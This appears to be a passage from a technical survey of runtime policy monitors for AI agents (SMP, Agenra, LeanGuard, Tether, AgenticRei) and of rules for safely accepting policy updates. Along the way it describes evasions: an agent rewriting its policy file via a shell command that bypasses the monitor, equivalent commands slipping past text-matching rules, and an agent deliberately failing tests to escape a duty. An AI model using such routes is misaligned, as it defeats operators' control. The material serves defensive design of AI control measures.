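where *D*₁ and *D*₂ list facts that must be present or absent, and *S* is a sequence of requests. The statement means that *S* can run from any state that satisfies *D*₁ and then ends in a state that satisfies *D*₂. There are three rules of proof. The empty sequence leaves *D*₁ as it is. A single request fits if *D*₁ includes its conditions and *D*₂ follows once its effects have been applied to *D*₁. Two sequences can be joined if the first ends with the constraint from which the second starts. The system is sound, so it proves only true statements, and complete, so it can account for every sequence that really leads to the target.

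The proof system leads to a search algorithm. Like the method of Armando and Ranise, the algorithm works backwards from a target, but it also returns the requests that lead there. Given a target *D*₂, it looks for a request whose effects *E* supply part of *D*₂ and contradict none of it. If *F* is the set of conditions of that request, the new target is

*D*₁ = (*D*₂ \ *E*) ∪ *F*

If the current state satisfies *D*₁, the algorithm has an answer. If not, it continues from *D*₁ and stores every target to avoid repeating work.

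Suppose the target is {`network(on)`} and the state has no ticket. Only `openNetwork` produces `network(on)`, and it requires a ticket, so the new target is {`ticket(agent)`}. Only `issue` produces that fact, and it has no conditions, so the search returns `issue(operator)` followed by `openNetwork(agent)`. If the analysis leaves out the operator's requests, the search finds no sequence, so the agent cannot open the network alone.

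Infinitely many sequences can reach a target, since the agent could repeat harmless requests forever. The algorithm discards a sequence if another one needs no stronger starting conditions, is at most as long, and uses no additional requests. Becker and Nanz prove that the remaining set is finite and that the search always ends.

The logic has been applied to a simplified policy for electronic health records, which forbids anyone from being active as an administrator and a clinician at the same time. Charlie, an administrator, can still read Bob's record in nine requests. He registers himself as a clinician and Bob as a patient, leaves the administrator role, activates the clinician role and asks Bob for consent. The policy requires Bob's consent, but it does not stop an administrator from making himself a clinician.

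The published algorithm covers only policies without variables, so the operator would have to write out R2 separately for each tool. With variables, requests can introduce unlimited new names, which also allowed Harrison and colleagues to prove the safety question undecidable. SMP also has no effects for refused requests, so it cannot express a rule that locks the agent out after three refusals. Becker and Nanz used a prototype to confirm their small examples but reported no tests on a working system.

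### Permissions that an action uses up

SMP can limit how many times an action is allowed, but only awkwardly. In one of its examples, a film shop lets a customer watch a bought film twice, which requires separate requests for the first and second viewing. *Agenra* (2026), by Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, presents a policy language for AI agents in which each permission has a quota. The monitor deducts a use from the quota before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails, so a retry counts as a second use. The user and the application each provide a list of permissions, and both lists must cover the action.

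The monitor goes through each list in order and charges the first matching permission that has quota left. Suppose an agent may delete B once and A once, and the permission for B comes first. Someone then widens that first permission to cover either A or B. The agent now has more permission than before, but the results are mixed:

| Requests | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| delete B, then A | both allowed | both allowed |
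| delete A, then B | both allowed | second refused |
| delete A, then A again | second refused | both allowed |

In the middle case, deleting A uses up the widened permission, and the remaining permission does not cover B. The change breaks a legitimate task and allows a forbidden one, yet a test that deleted B first would pass. The same could happen to a coding agent with one-time permissions to reset its memory and its tool registry.

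The problem remains however the monitor chooses which permission to use up. Shivakumar and colleagues restate a result that Barth and Mitchell published in 2006 for digital-rights licences. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each can be used only once. When a request for A arrives, the monitor must use up one of them without knowing whether B or C will be requested later. If it uses the first, a later request for B fails, and if it uses the second, a later request for C fails.

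Shivakumar and colleagues therefore keep the fixed order and check each revision of the policy. A revision preserves all existing tasks if every successful charge under the old policy has a successful counterpart under the new one, and the two sets of counters stay suitably related afterwards. By induction, any sequence of charges that worked before will still work. Raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, and swapping two neighbouring permissions that never match the same request all meet this condition. For other revisions, one program generates a candidate relation between the counters and another checks it.

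The checker and the core of the monitor are written in Lean, a programming language that also lets people state theorems about their programs and have a small program verify the proofs. The proofs cover the functions the monitor runs, so there is no separate model that could differ from them.

Shivakumar and colleagues tested the checks on 51 revisions that they wrote themselves, including all 24 orderings of a policy with four permissions. A separate program established that 21 of the revisions preserved every task. The checks certified those 21 and none of the other 30. Sixteen certificates came from the simple conditions and five from proposed relations. This is a good result, but the set is small and does not show how often real revisions would pass. The researchers also certified one change from a public application, which doubled a quota from five messages to ten. Their model was inexact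 because the application refunds failed messages and resets the quota over time.

A certificate does not show that the new policy is safe. For example, adding a second permission to delete A preserves every old task but also lets the agent delete A twice. When no certificate applies, Agenra can search all sequences up to a chosen length for forbidden ones, but the search slows quickly as that length increases. In one example with six tools, it took 0.8 seconds for six events and 154 seconds for eight.

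In trials with the Qwen model, an attack produced 15 unauthorized messages in 20 attempts without a guard, and none with Agenra. A guard that the same team wrote by hand did equally well, so Agenra's advantage is that a program can analyse its quotas and revisions.

### Rules that read a log

A rule can only test what the state records. Suppose the coding agent may publish a release only if the tests have passed since its last edit. In SMP, a passing test inserts the fact `tested`, and every request that edits the code must remove that fact. If the rule for one such request omits the removal, the agent can publish untested code.

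Another approach is to keep a log of events and let the rules refer to it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes three operators for this. `PREVIOUS` tests the last relevant event, `ONCE` tests whether something has ever happened, and `SINCE` tests whether a condition has held continuously since some event. The release rule then needs only one condition, that no edit has occurred `SINCE` the tests passed, and the editing rules need no change.

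LeanGuard allows an action if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation produces no error. Cedar, by contrast, ignores a prohibition whose evaluation fails. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the program's decisions match an independent definition of the rules in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. The monitor also records an approved action before it runs, so the agent cannot repeat a one-time action while the outcome of the first attempt is still unknown.

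LeanGuard was tested with five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. The models carried out at least 33 actions that the policy forbids without LeanGuard, and none with it. The share of tasks completed went from 72.7% to 70.9% when the monitor explained its refusals, which was not a significant change. On a second benchmark, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents in that test had no permission to write anything, so much of the reduction in successful attacks was due to a very restrictive policy.

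### Labels that carry the history

Tether, the system described in *Tether* (2026) by Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, summarises the past in labels instead of keeping a log for its rules to search. Every file and network address has a label for how confidential and how trustworthy its content is. The agent's context, meaning the text the model has taken in, has a label too. Tether also records whether the agent has ordinary or administrator privileges. Each action updates the labels in a fixed way. For example, when the agent reads an untrusted web page, its context is labelled untrusted, and when it copies a secret file, the copy is labelled secret.

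This suits the memory problem from the first section, where an agent stored untrusted tool output as a rule for itself. In Tether's language, the operator could write:

```
rule clean_memory : on write(dest, key)
  if ¬(dest ∈ MemoryFiles) ∨ Taint.I ⊑ Trusted
  then allow else deny "untrusted memory write"
```

`Taint.I` is the trust label of the agent's context, and `⊑` means "no higher than", with untrusted ranked above trusted. Once the agent has read an untrusted page, the monitor blocks any write to memory. Copying, appending and downloading would need similar rules, because Tether treats them as separate actions. The rule is strict because no action in the published version makes the context trusted again, though Sistla and colleagues say one would be easy to add.

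Tether finds out what a command does by running it on a disposable copy of the file system, rather than relying on its text. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, and infers from them actions such as `copy` or `uploadNet`. If the policy allows these actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards the changes. When Tether can't tell whether data passed from one file to another, it assumes the data did.

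Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged, that the order of the rules does not matter, and that no added rule can override a refusal. They also proved seven properties of their own test policy for action sequences of any length. For example, an agent cannot change protected files other than caches after it has taken in sensitive, secret or untrusted data. An operator could list the policy file and the log as protected. Unlike the running example, the test policy allows any action that no rule forbids.

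The proofs start from the inferred actions and do not show that the inference is correct. Sistla and colleagues tested the inference with random workflows and with an agent instructed to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of repairs.

On recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones. These figures cover only runs whose actions Tether can model, which excludes background processes and databases. They also exclude attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. The team refined Tether's policy on benchmark runs, so the error rate on unfamiliar tasks could be higher.

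### Typed tools and shell commands

Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, a language from Amazon Web Services that adds conditions on past events to Cedar. The comparison uses a rule that forbids the agent from uploading a file after copying confidential data into it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that Dogwood's public repository contains a reference interpreter that is not meant for production.

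If the agent copies files with a typed tool, whose requests have separate fields for source and destination, each event in the log names both files. The rule can then match the copy's destination with the file in the upload request. The match is exact for a single copy made within the period the rule covers, which is at most 24 hours by default.

If the agent uses a general shell tool, the log contains only the text of each command. Dogwood can compare that text with a fixed string but cannot extract a file name from it, so the rule has to quote a command such as `cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt`. The rule does not match `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt`, which has the same result. Zhang and Zhang expressed this difficulty as *Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)*. The text of a command may not show its effect, but the fields of a typed request do, provided that the tool does what they suggest.

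The typed rule has gaps too. If the agent copies the data to a temporary file and then to the report, catching it takes a second rule that links the two copies. With *m* kinds of copying action and chains of up to *k* steps, the number of patterns is

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

which is already 120 for three kinds of action and four steps. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the confidential one, but it would also block harmless uploads. Tether needs one rule for chains of any length, since each copy inherits the label. Sistla and colleagues wrote the Dogwood rules themselves and could not run Dogwood on their benchmarks, so this is an argument from the design of the languages and not a measured result. A newer sandbox for Dogwood also narrows the gap by recording which files its built-in commands read and write.

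If the coding agent has a shell, the operator therefore needs to back up R5 with something like Tether, or with operating system file permissions that deny the agent access to the log.

### What each language covers

| | What it records about the past | What its developers proved | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMP | facts that earlier requests inserted or removed | the proof system is sound and complete, and the search ends for policies without variables | that the program guarding the resources applies the rules correctly |
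| Agenra | quotas used, results obtained, origins of data | certified revisions preserve existing tasks | the Python code around the core, the descriptions of tools, and that calls run one at a time |
| LeanGuard | a log of events | the program matches its definition in temporal logic | the facts supplied to it, and that every important action passes through it |
| Tether | labels on files, addresses and the agent's context | general properties of the rules, and seven properties of one policy | the operating system, the inference from system calls, and the initial labels |

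SMP and Agenra are more useful for planning, because they can show where a series of requests leads or whether a revision breaks a task. Tether is better suited to an agent with a shell. Agenra protects its own interface but does not isolate arbitrary Python code, so a coding agent that could run code in the same process might get around that protection. None of the four can make an agent act, so R4, the duty to install security updates within 24 hours, needs different treatment.

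In all four, the rules themselves stay fixed while the agent works. In the running example, an accepted proposal changes them. SMP can represent some of these changes by storing permissions as facts:

```
accept(operator, S, K) ← proposed(S, K) ⊗ −proposed(S, K) ⊗ +mayWrite(S, K)
write(S, K)            ← mayWrite(S, K)
```

Here `S` is a subject and `K` a component. When the operator accepts a proposal, the subject gains the right to write the component, and the search algorithm can include that step once the variables have been written out. This works only for forms of proposal that the policy's author foresaw. A proposal for a new kind of rule, such as a quota where there was none, still changes the policy's text and falls outside the analysis.

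## Permission, obligation and power to update

R4 requires the coding agent to install security updates within 24 hours, but no rule permits it to do so. Logicians who study duties and permissions usually adopt an axiom that rules out requiring an action without permitting it.

### The deontic operators

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its three operators correspond to the three modes in the running example. If *p* stands for "the agent installs update *u*", then:

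- O*p* means that *p* is obligatory;
- P*p* means that *p* is permitted;
- F*p* means that *p* is forbidden.

The standard theory defines F*p* as O¬*p*, a duty not to do *p*, and P*p* as ¬O¬*p*, the absence of such a duty. For each situation it imagines a set of ideal alternatives, in which everyone meets every duty. O*p* is true if *p* happens in all of these alternatives, and P*p* is true if it happens in at least one. As long as there is at least one ideal alternative, it follows that

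O*p* → P*p*

so whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) traces this theory to a 1951 paper by the philosopher G. H. von Wright and describes the theory as largely static and not directly executable. A monitor, by contrast, has to answer requests, and it takes permissions and duties from separate sets of rules. For update *u*, R4 yields O*p*, but no `permit` rule yields P*p*. The axiom describes coherent sets of norms, and this policy is not coherent because the agent cannot comply with all of it.

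A programmer could enforce the axiom by treating every `require` rule as a `permit` rule too, but that would be risky here. R2 requires a signature before the agent adds a tool, while R4 applies to any security update, signed or not. If R4 also granted permission, anyone who could get a file labelled as a security update could change the agent's tools.

### Weak and strong permission

An action is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if some rule allows it. For example, if no written rule forbids or allows the agent to withdraw one of its own proposals from the queue, the agent has only weak permission to do so.

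Whether weak permission is enough depends on the default. It is enough under Tether's test policy, but the running example denies by default, so the agent needs strong permission for everything it does. In the standard theory, P expresses weak permission, because it means only that there is no duty to refrain. An operator who has checked that no rule forbids the installation therefore still doesn't know whether the monitor will allow it.

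The difference also matters when the operator later prohibits an action. If the action was only weakly permitted, the prohibition fills a gap. If a rule had granted permission, the prohibition contradicts that rule, and someone should find out which one the operator meant.

### Power

Permission concerns whether an agent may do something. Power is the ability to perform a recognised act that changes what is permitted or required. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated the two in 1913, when he analysed the different things lawyers meant by "a right". For example, a person who can make a valid will has a power, because signing it changes what other people may do with the property.

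Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave power a formal treatment in 1996. They start from the fact that institutions treat some acts as having effects beyond the physical ones, and write

*A* ⇒ₛ *B*

to mean that in institution *s*, act *A* counts as bringing about *B*. An agent has the power to bring about *B* if some act of that agent counts as doing so. The formula does not mention permission, so an agent can have either without the other.

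The coding agent could have the power to amend its policy without having permission. R3b forbids it to write the policy file, but suppose the harness loads whatever the file contains at the start of each session. If the agent writes the file with a shell command that bypasses the monitor, it breaks R3b, but its text still takes effect as the new policy, because in this harness writing the file counts as amending the policy, whoever does it. The operator can also remove the power by having the harness load only versions that carry the operator's signature.

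Someone can also have permission without power. Suppose the company's handbook allows a maintenance engineer to approve new tools, but nobody has registered her key with the monitor. If she signs a tool, her signature does not put it on the signed list.

An operator who resolves the clash over R4 by giving the agent a right is exercising a power. A policy can also make it a duty to exercise a power, for instance by requiring the operator to grant the right by a certain time. An analysis of R4 then has to cover duties and rights together.

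### Duties that depend on rights and change them

*On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations* (Irwin, Yu and Winsborough, 2006) provides a model for this. An obligation has the form

*obl*(*s*, *a*, *O*, [*t*ₛ, *t*ₑ])

where subject *s* must perform action *a* on the objects *O* between times *t*ₛ and *t*ₑ. It is invalid if the deadline had already passed when the system assigned it. Otherwise it is pending until the subject fulfils it or the deadline passes, which makes it violated. The deadline is essential, because without one there is no moment at which anyone can say that the subject has failed.

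A rule in the model has a condition and a set of new obligations. If the condition holds, the subject may act, and acting brings the obligations into force, possibly for someone else. For example, in a system for reviewing conference papers, the chair may assign a paper to a reviewer who is not one of its authors, and the reviewer must then submit a review by the deadline. Submitting the review creates two more duties, to attend the discussion and to vote. Each of these obligatory actions needs permission, just as a voluntary one would. Actions can also change who has which rights, so one person may have a duty to grant a right that another person needs to fulfil their own duty.

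Irwin and colleagues considered when a system should let an obligation arise. If it refused every obligation that the subject might be unable to fulfil, it would refuse almost all of them. For example, it could stop a chief executive from editing a file because the board might dismiss her in the next five minutes. Accepting any obligation that the subject could conceivably fulfil would be no better, because the system could then give a mailroom clerk a duty that he could perform only if the board made him chief executive within five minutes.

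They settled on a property called accountability. A state is accountable if everyone will be able to fulfil their obligations provided that everyone else fulfils theirs. If an obligation then goes unfulfilled, the first person who failed to act is responsible. There are two versions:

- a state is strongly accountable if each subject will have the necessary right throughout the time window of the obligation;
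- a state is weakly accountable if each subject will have it at the deadline.

Suppose Alice must read a file between times 10 and 20 but has no right to read it, and Bob must give her that right between times 5 and 15. If Alice tries at time 12 and Bob plans to act at time 14, she fails although neither of them has done anything wrong, so the state is not strongly accountable. It is still weakly accountable, because she can read the file at time 20 unless Bob has neglected his duty.

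Irwin and colleagues recommend the strong version for people whose schedules the system does not know, such as staff with flexible hours. They also mention, but do not develop, a weaker promise than either version, that the right will exist at some moment in the window. This promise suits an AI agent better than an employee, because a program could keep checking for a moment that most people would miss.

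### How hard accountability is to check

No program can decide accountability for every system in the model. The proof uses a single action that advances a Turing machine by one step and creates a duty to repeat the action at the next moment. The action is allowed only while the machine is running. If the machine halts, a duty remains that the subject cannot perform, so checking accountability would reveal whether the machine halts.

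The problem is easy to solve when three conditions hold: fulfilling a duty never creates another, a subject who meets a rule's condition continues to meet it, and the order of actions makes no difference. To check the strong version, a program takes each duty in turn and tests whether the subject would have the right at the start of the window if everyone else acted as late as possible. For the weak version, it tests the end of the window instead. With *n* pending duties and *m* rules, the running time grows as *n*²*m* for the strong version and *nm* for the weak one. If a system meets only two of the conditions, both versions are co-NP-hard in general, so no known method is always fast.

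The second condition is unrealistic because it means nobody ever loses a right. Irwin and colleagues therefore also study a version of the access matrix in which actions grant and revoke rights. They keep the actions that create duties separate from the actions that duties can require. Checking strong accountability then takes time proportional to at most *n*⁴*m*², while checking weak accountability remains co-NP-hard. The weak version is harder because it allows dependent duties to overlap, so a program has to work out which orders of events are possible.

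These results did not show whether the checks were fast enough to use. Pontual (2011) addressed this in *Practical User Obligation Systems That Affect and Depend on Authorizations*, using a simplified form of role-based access control. His algorithm for strong accountability takes time proportional to *n*² log *n* times the size of the policy, and in his tests it ran in under 8 milliseconds even on very large inputs. Weak accountability is co-NP-complete in his model, even if each action has a single rule whose condition is a plain list of requirements. Two methods for checking it often worked on moderate inputs (200 to 2,000 obligations), provided that dependent obligations did not overlap too much. If obligations can create further obligations, strong accountability also becomes co-NP-complete, though he gives efficient procedures for restricted cases.

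### The coding agent's duty

In the 2006 model, obligations arise only from actions. Irwin and colleagues leave duties triggered by outside events to future work, and R4 is such a duty. One can get around this by treating the vendor's release of an update as an action at hour 0. The agent then has the obligation

*obl*(*agent*, *install*, (*u*, *tools*), [0, 24])

and no right to install anything. The state is not accountable in either sense, because the agent lacks the right at every moment from hour 0 to hour 24. A monitor can normally keep a system accountable by refusing an action that would create an impossible duty, but it cannot refuse a vendor's release.

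Suppose the policy also requires the operator to grant the right. Time advances in steps of one hour, and a change takes effect one step after the action. The result depends on the windows:

| Operator's duties | Agent's window | Strongly accountable? | Weakly accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | hours 0–24 | no | no |
| grant the right by hour 12 | hours 0–24 | no | yes |
| grant the right by hour 12 | hours 13–24 | yes | yes |
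| grant the right by hour 12, revoke it between hours 18 and 20 | hours 0–24 | no | no |

The third arrangement is the easiest to reason about, but granting the right at hour 2 does not help the operator, because the agent's window does not open until hour 13. In the fourth arrangement, the agent can be sure of having the right from hour 13 to hour 18. An agent that retries every hour would install the update in time, although the state fails both definitions. Limiting how long the agent has the right is sensible, so the formal definitions are stricter here than the operator needs.

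A monitor that protects accountability also restricts the operator. If the operator wants to revoke the agent's right at hour 15, while the duty is pending, the monitor should refuse because the agent could then no longer comply. Pontual accepts that administrators will often need to override such refusals. If an agent may have been compromised, the operator should always be able to revoke a right first and deal afterwards with the duty the agent can no longer fulfil.

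### Restoring accountability

The system can also stop being accountable because someone fails to act. If the operator misses the deadline at hour 12, the agent cannot install the update. Pontual gives administrators ways to find which other duties such a failure affects.

He distinguishes three kinds of dependence. The agent's duty to install the update depends positively on the operator's grant, because the grant supplies the right it needs. A duty depends negatively on a later one if postponing it past the later one would make it impossible. For example, the agent could not install the update after the planned revocation. In antagonistic dependence, changing the order of two duties affects a third. Suppose the operator must revoke an old right at hour 2 and grant a new one at hour 6. If the revocation slips to hour 8, it removes the new right and the agent cannot install the update.

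An administrator can start from the failed duties and collect every duty that depends positively on them, directly or through other duties. Pontual calls this set a slice and proves that removing the whole slice leaves the system accountable if it was accountable before. The administrator can also reschedule duties, reassign them, add new ones that supply missing rights, or combine these methods. Rescheduling requires a larger slice covering all three kinds of dependence.

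None of this guarantees that the agent can fulfil a particular duty. A hard deadline that has passed cannot be met, and even when a solution exists, finding it can take too long. Pontual leaves open the problem of computing slices efficiently. His dependencies also cover only rights. For example, if the agent must later report on how the installation went, that duty makes no sense without the installation, but the slice would include the installation only if the duty also needed a right that the installation supplied.

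### AOPL and conflicts between duties and permissions

Accountability concerns whether duties and rights will be compatible over time, but a policy language can also reveal a conflict in a single state. *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems* (Gelfond and Lobo, 2008) defines the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL) for agents that act in a changing environment. An AOPL rule specifies whether an action is permitted, or whether the agent is obliged to perform it or refrain from it. Strict rules have no exceptions, while rules marked `normally` are defaults that a conflicting strict rule or a preferred default can override. A program translates the rules into a logic program and computes which conclusions hold in a given state.

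The clash over R4 looks like this:

```
r4: obl(install(U)) if security(U), lastHour(U), ¬installed(U)
d0: normally ¬permitted(install(U))
```

An obligation in AOPL applies to the action the agent takes in the current state, so the policy must express the 24-hour deadline as a fact, `lastHour(U)`. If the agent has not installed update *u* by then, the policy yields both `obl(install(u))` and `¬permitted(install(u))`. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, call such a pair a modality conflict. The strict rule does not override the default, because one rule overrides another only if their conclusions are direct opposites, such as `permitted(e)` and `¬permitted(e)`. AOPL therefore counts this policy as consistent although the agent cannot comply with it.

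The conflict can go unnoticed because AOPL does not equate "not permitted" with "obliged not to". Tummala and Inclezan believe that Gelfond and Lobo left the two separate so that policy authors could choose their own interpretation. An author who wants them to be equivalent can add two rules:

```
¬permitted(E) if obl(¬E)
obl(¬E)       if ¬permitted(E)
```

For the coding agent, this turns the conflict into one between a duty to install the update and a duty not to. To impose the standard axiom, the author would instead write `permitted(E) if obl(E)`. As a strict rule, it overrides the default `d0`, so the agent may install the update. If a strict rule prohibited the installation, the program would have no solution, which would at least alert the author to the problem. The drawback, as described earlier, is that every duty then creates a right.

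AOPL also separates strong permission from the absence of a rule. An action is strongly compliant if the policy implies that it is permitted, non-compliant if the policy implies that it is not, and underspecified if neither follows. If the policy's author deleted `d0`, the installation would be underspecified, and the agent's designer would have to decide what the agent should do then. *A Formal Framework for Policy Analysis*, by Craven, Lobo and colleagues, likewise combines authorization and obligation rules with a model of how the system changes.

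In recent work on AOPL, Tummala and Inclezan study agents that may break a rule deliberately. They attach penalty points to rules, and a planner minimises either total penalty or total time first. In one of their driving examples, the emergency plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 penalty points, while the normal plan takes 67 units and incurs none. Some rules can be absolute, such as stopping for pedestrians. They tested the planner in two small simulated domains. In a building with nine rooms, it needed less than half a second per problem, while an earlier planner took two to four seconds. On a map with 14 locations, it took between 4 and 19 seconds, while the earlier planner took less than two, partly because the new planner also optimised driving speeds.

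Penalties work differently in the running example, where the monitor is outside the agent. If the penalty for missing R4 were higher than the penalty for an unauthorized installation, the planner would choose to install the update, but the monitor would still block it. Penalties could help the agent choose between duties that compete for its time, but they should not determine whether it may take actions such as altering the log.

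Merhout and Inclezan use the same penalties to explain an agent's choices. When a person asks why the agent did something, their program forces the opposite choice, runs the planner again and reports which rules the new plan breaks. They tried this on a nurse-scheduling agent and showed two explanations to 12 people. Nine of the 12 said each explanation made sense at first reading, but five wanted more information from one of the explanations. An operator could use the same method to ask why an agent did not install an update, though a survey this small is weak evidence of how well it would work.

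### AgenticRei

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a prototype that applies duties and permissions while an agent runs. It uses Rei, an older policy language, and a logic engine that is separate from the model. The prototype intercepts each tool call or message to another agent and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. The engine then permits the action, prohibits it or denies it by default. Internal errors also lead to denial.

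AgenticRei can attach a duty to a permission. In one example, an agent may install software on a managed computer but must then notify the chief information security officer. When the engine permits the installation, the system registers the duty with a deadline, then returns the result to the agent with the text of the duty included. If the agent misses the deadline, the system alerts someone. Registration is automatic, but the system can only monitor whether the agent fulfils the duty. Joshi and colleagues plan to accept signed receipts, for instance from the officer's own system, as proof that the agent has done so.

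A dispensation releases an agent from a duty. In one payments example, an agent that makes a large payment must file a report with the authorities within 15 days, and a dispensation waives the report if the recipient belongs to an exempt class. The dispensation does not affect whether the agent may make the payment.

Priorities between named rules settle conflicts. For example, the policy prohibits the export of regulated data but gives priority to a rule that permits it if the agent has a waiver from a named compliance authority. A waiver from anyone else has no effect, so the policy also specifies who has the power to waive the prohibition. This is more flexible than Cedar's deny-overrides rule, but a single priority statement could also override R3b or R5, so the operator has to protect the priorities as closely as the rules.

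The software example also shows that writing duties and permissions in one language does not make them consistent. Its policy denies actions by default and permits the installation, but has no rule that permits the notification. Since AgenticRei intercepts messages as well as tool calls, the agent could not fulfil its duty to notify unless another policy allowed the message. Joshi and colleagues describe no check for accountability and acknowledge that Rei currently lacks static analysis that would find conflicts in advance.

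The paper's evaluation is preliminary. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds on a single computer, including looking up any duty. The prototype only simulates credential checks, comparing the issuer's name with a list instead of verifying a signature. The paper reports no trials of whether agents fulfil their duties or whether the system withstands attacks.

### Resolving the clash

The operator of the coding agent can grant the missing right, waive the duty, or give the duty to someone who already has the right.

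Granting the right takes one new rule:

```
R8   permit agent install(u) tools
         when security(u) and signed(u)
         then tools := tools updated by u
```

R8 grants less than adding the agent to `registry_writers`, which would let it write anything to the registry. But the duty in R4 applies to every security update and the permission in R8 only to signed ones, so the two still conflict over unsigned updates. A permission has to cover every case in which the duty applies. Dropping `signed(u)` from R8 would achieve that, but it would also let the agent install code that nobody has approved. Even with the signature requirement, the agent gains lasting authority to change its own tools, and a malicious update that the operator signs by mistake will reach those tools without further review.

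To waive the duty, the language needs a fourth mode, `waive`, which cancels a matching `require` rule:

```
R9   waive agent install(u) tools when not signed(u)
```

The agent gains no authority, but unsigned updates stay uninstalled, so the security flaws they would fix remain. The agent must also be unable to bring about the condition. If R9 waived the duty whenever the tests failed, an agent that could edit the tests could make them fail and so escape the duty.

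Replacing `agent` with `operator` in R4 would instead give the duty to the operator. The operator can already write the tool registry, so the state would be strongly accountable without a new right. However, a person would have to be available within 24 hours of every release, including at weekends. The agent could help by proposing each update as soon as it appears, but R3a lets it propose changes only to the policy. A duty to propose tool updates would need its own `permit` rule to avoid the same clash.

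Signed updates suit the agent, while unsigned ones call for a person's judgement. The operator can therefore keep R8 and R9, narrow R4 to signed updates, and add a duty of their own:

```
R4   require agent install(u) tools
         when security(u) and signed(u)
         within 24h of release(u)
R10  require operator decide(u)
         when security(u)
         within 12h of release(u)
```

Here `decide` means signing the update or rejecting it. If the operator signs at the last moment, the agent still has 12 hours. R4 and R8 now have the same condition, and no `forbid` rule covers the tools, so the agent has the right to install an update whenever it has the duty to. If the operator withdraws a signature after the duty has arisen, the agent loses the right and R9 cancels the duty. The agent's duty is therefore strongly accountable. The agent is at fault if a signed update is still not installed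 after 24 hours, and the operator is at fault if nobody has signed or rejected an update after 12 hours.

The arrangement still requires a person to examine each security update, and its safety depends on how carefully they do so.

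## Which changes to the policy are safe to accept

R3a lets the coding agent propose changes to its own policy, and so far the operator has judged each proposal by hand. An operator who receives dozens of proposals a week would want the monitor to accept the harmless ones automatically. That requires a rule about changing rules, and an accepted proposal could change this rule too unless something exempts it.

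### Rules that govern their own amendment

Constitutions have the same problem. In 1969 the Danish jurist Alf Ross published a puzzle about section 88 of the Danish constitution, which sets out the procedure for amending the constitution. If the country follows that procedure to replace section 88 with an easier one, the new section owes its validity to the old one. But the new section also contradicts the old one, which allows amendment only by its own procedure. Ross argued that a premise cannot validly imply a conclusion that contradicts it, so section 88 cannot make its replacement valid. He therefore placed above it an unwritten norm that no procedure can amend. This norm requires obedience to the authority that section 88 sets up until that authority names a successor, then to the successor, and so on.

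The American philosopher Peter Suber replied in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) that legal change is not a deduction. Legal systems have amended their own amendment clauses, and courts and citizens have accepted the changes. In Suber's view, this acceptance makes the new clause valid even if the change is contradictory in formal logic.

The logical puzzle matters little for a monitor, because the old and new policies never apply together. The policy is part of the state, so the old policy decides whether to accept a change and the new one applies from the next state on. The practical danger remains, because an agent that can use an amendment rule to loosen that same rule needs to pass a strict test only once. A monitor also has no equivalent of Suber's courts and citizens, who can refuse to accept an amendment.

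One usual remedy is a higher rule that nobody can amend by using the rules below it, like Ross's norm. Suber used a milder version in Nomic, a game in which each move is a proposal to change the rules. Some of its rules override the others, and the players can amend one of these only after a unanimous vote to demote it. The other remedy is to let only a separate party make amendments, as R3b does by letting only the operator change the policy file.

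*When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from operating systems. SELinux, a security layer for Linux, separates asking for a decision from loading a new policy. Its `neverallow` rules also make the policy compiler reject any rule that would allow a listed operation.

### Updates and the denied set

Fei and colleagues study coding agents whose operators let another party, such as a plugin, a team's approval service or a phone app, answer permission prompts. They start from a flaw in Claude Code that let a party trusted only to answer prompts also change the operator's rules, and ask which changes a harness can safely accept from such a party.

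Fei and colleagues do not study agents that edit their own policies, so applying their results to the coding agent is an inference. The inference is fairly direct, because the proofs depend on which updates reach the policy, not on who or what sends them. They also say that the reasoning extends to other state used in later decisions, such as instruction files.

The model has four parts:

- a policy *R* is a finite collection of rules;
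- its denied set *M(R)* contains every action that the policy refuses;
- an update *u* turns the policy *R* into the policy *u(R)*;
- a filter decides whether to apply each update.

A run starts from the operator's policy *R*₀ and produces a sequence *R*₀, *R*₁, *R*₂, … If the filter accepts the update *u* at step *t*, then *R*ₜ₊₁ = *u*(*R*ₜ), and otherwise *R*ₜ₊₁ = *R*ₜ. The filter is safe if no policy in any run permits an action that *R*₀ refuses, which means that *M*(*R*ₜ) ⊇ *M*(*R*₀) at every step.

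Suppose the filter can read the current rules but has no record of who wrote them. It is then safe if and only if it accepts an update *u* at a policy *R* only when

*M(u(R)) ⊇ M(R)*

so that everything the policy refuses now, it still refuses afterwards.

The condition is sufficient because no step removes anything from the denied set. *M*(*R*₁) contains *M*(*R*₀), *M*(*R*₂) contains *M*(*R*₁), and so on by induction.

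To see that the condition is necessary, suppose the filter accepts an update at *R* that removes an action *a* from the denied set. In another run, *R* might be the policy the operator wrote at the start. The filter is therefore unsafe because, given the same rules and update, it would accept again and let the agent do *a*, which the operator had denied.

The bound is tight. Accepting every update that meets the condition is safe, so the operator has no reason to be stricter, but accepting even one more is unsafe for some starting policy. A better algorithm cannot safely accept more updates unless it has more information.

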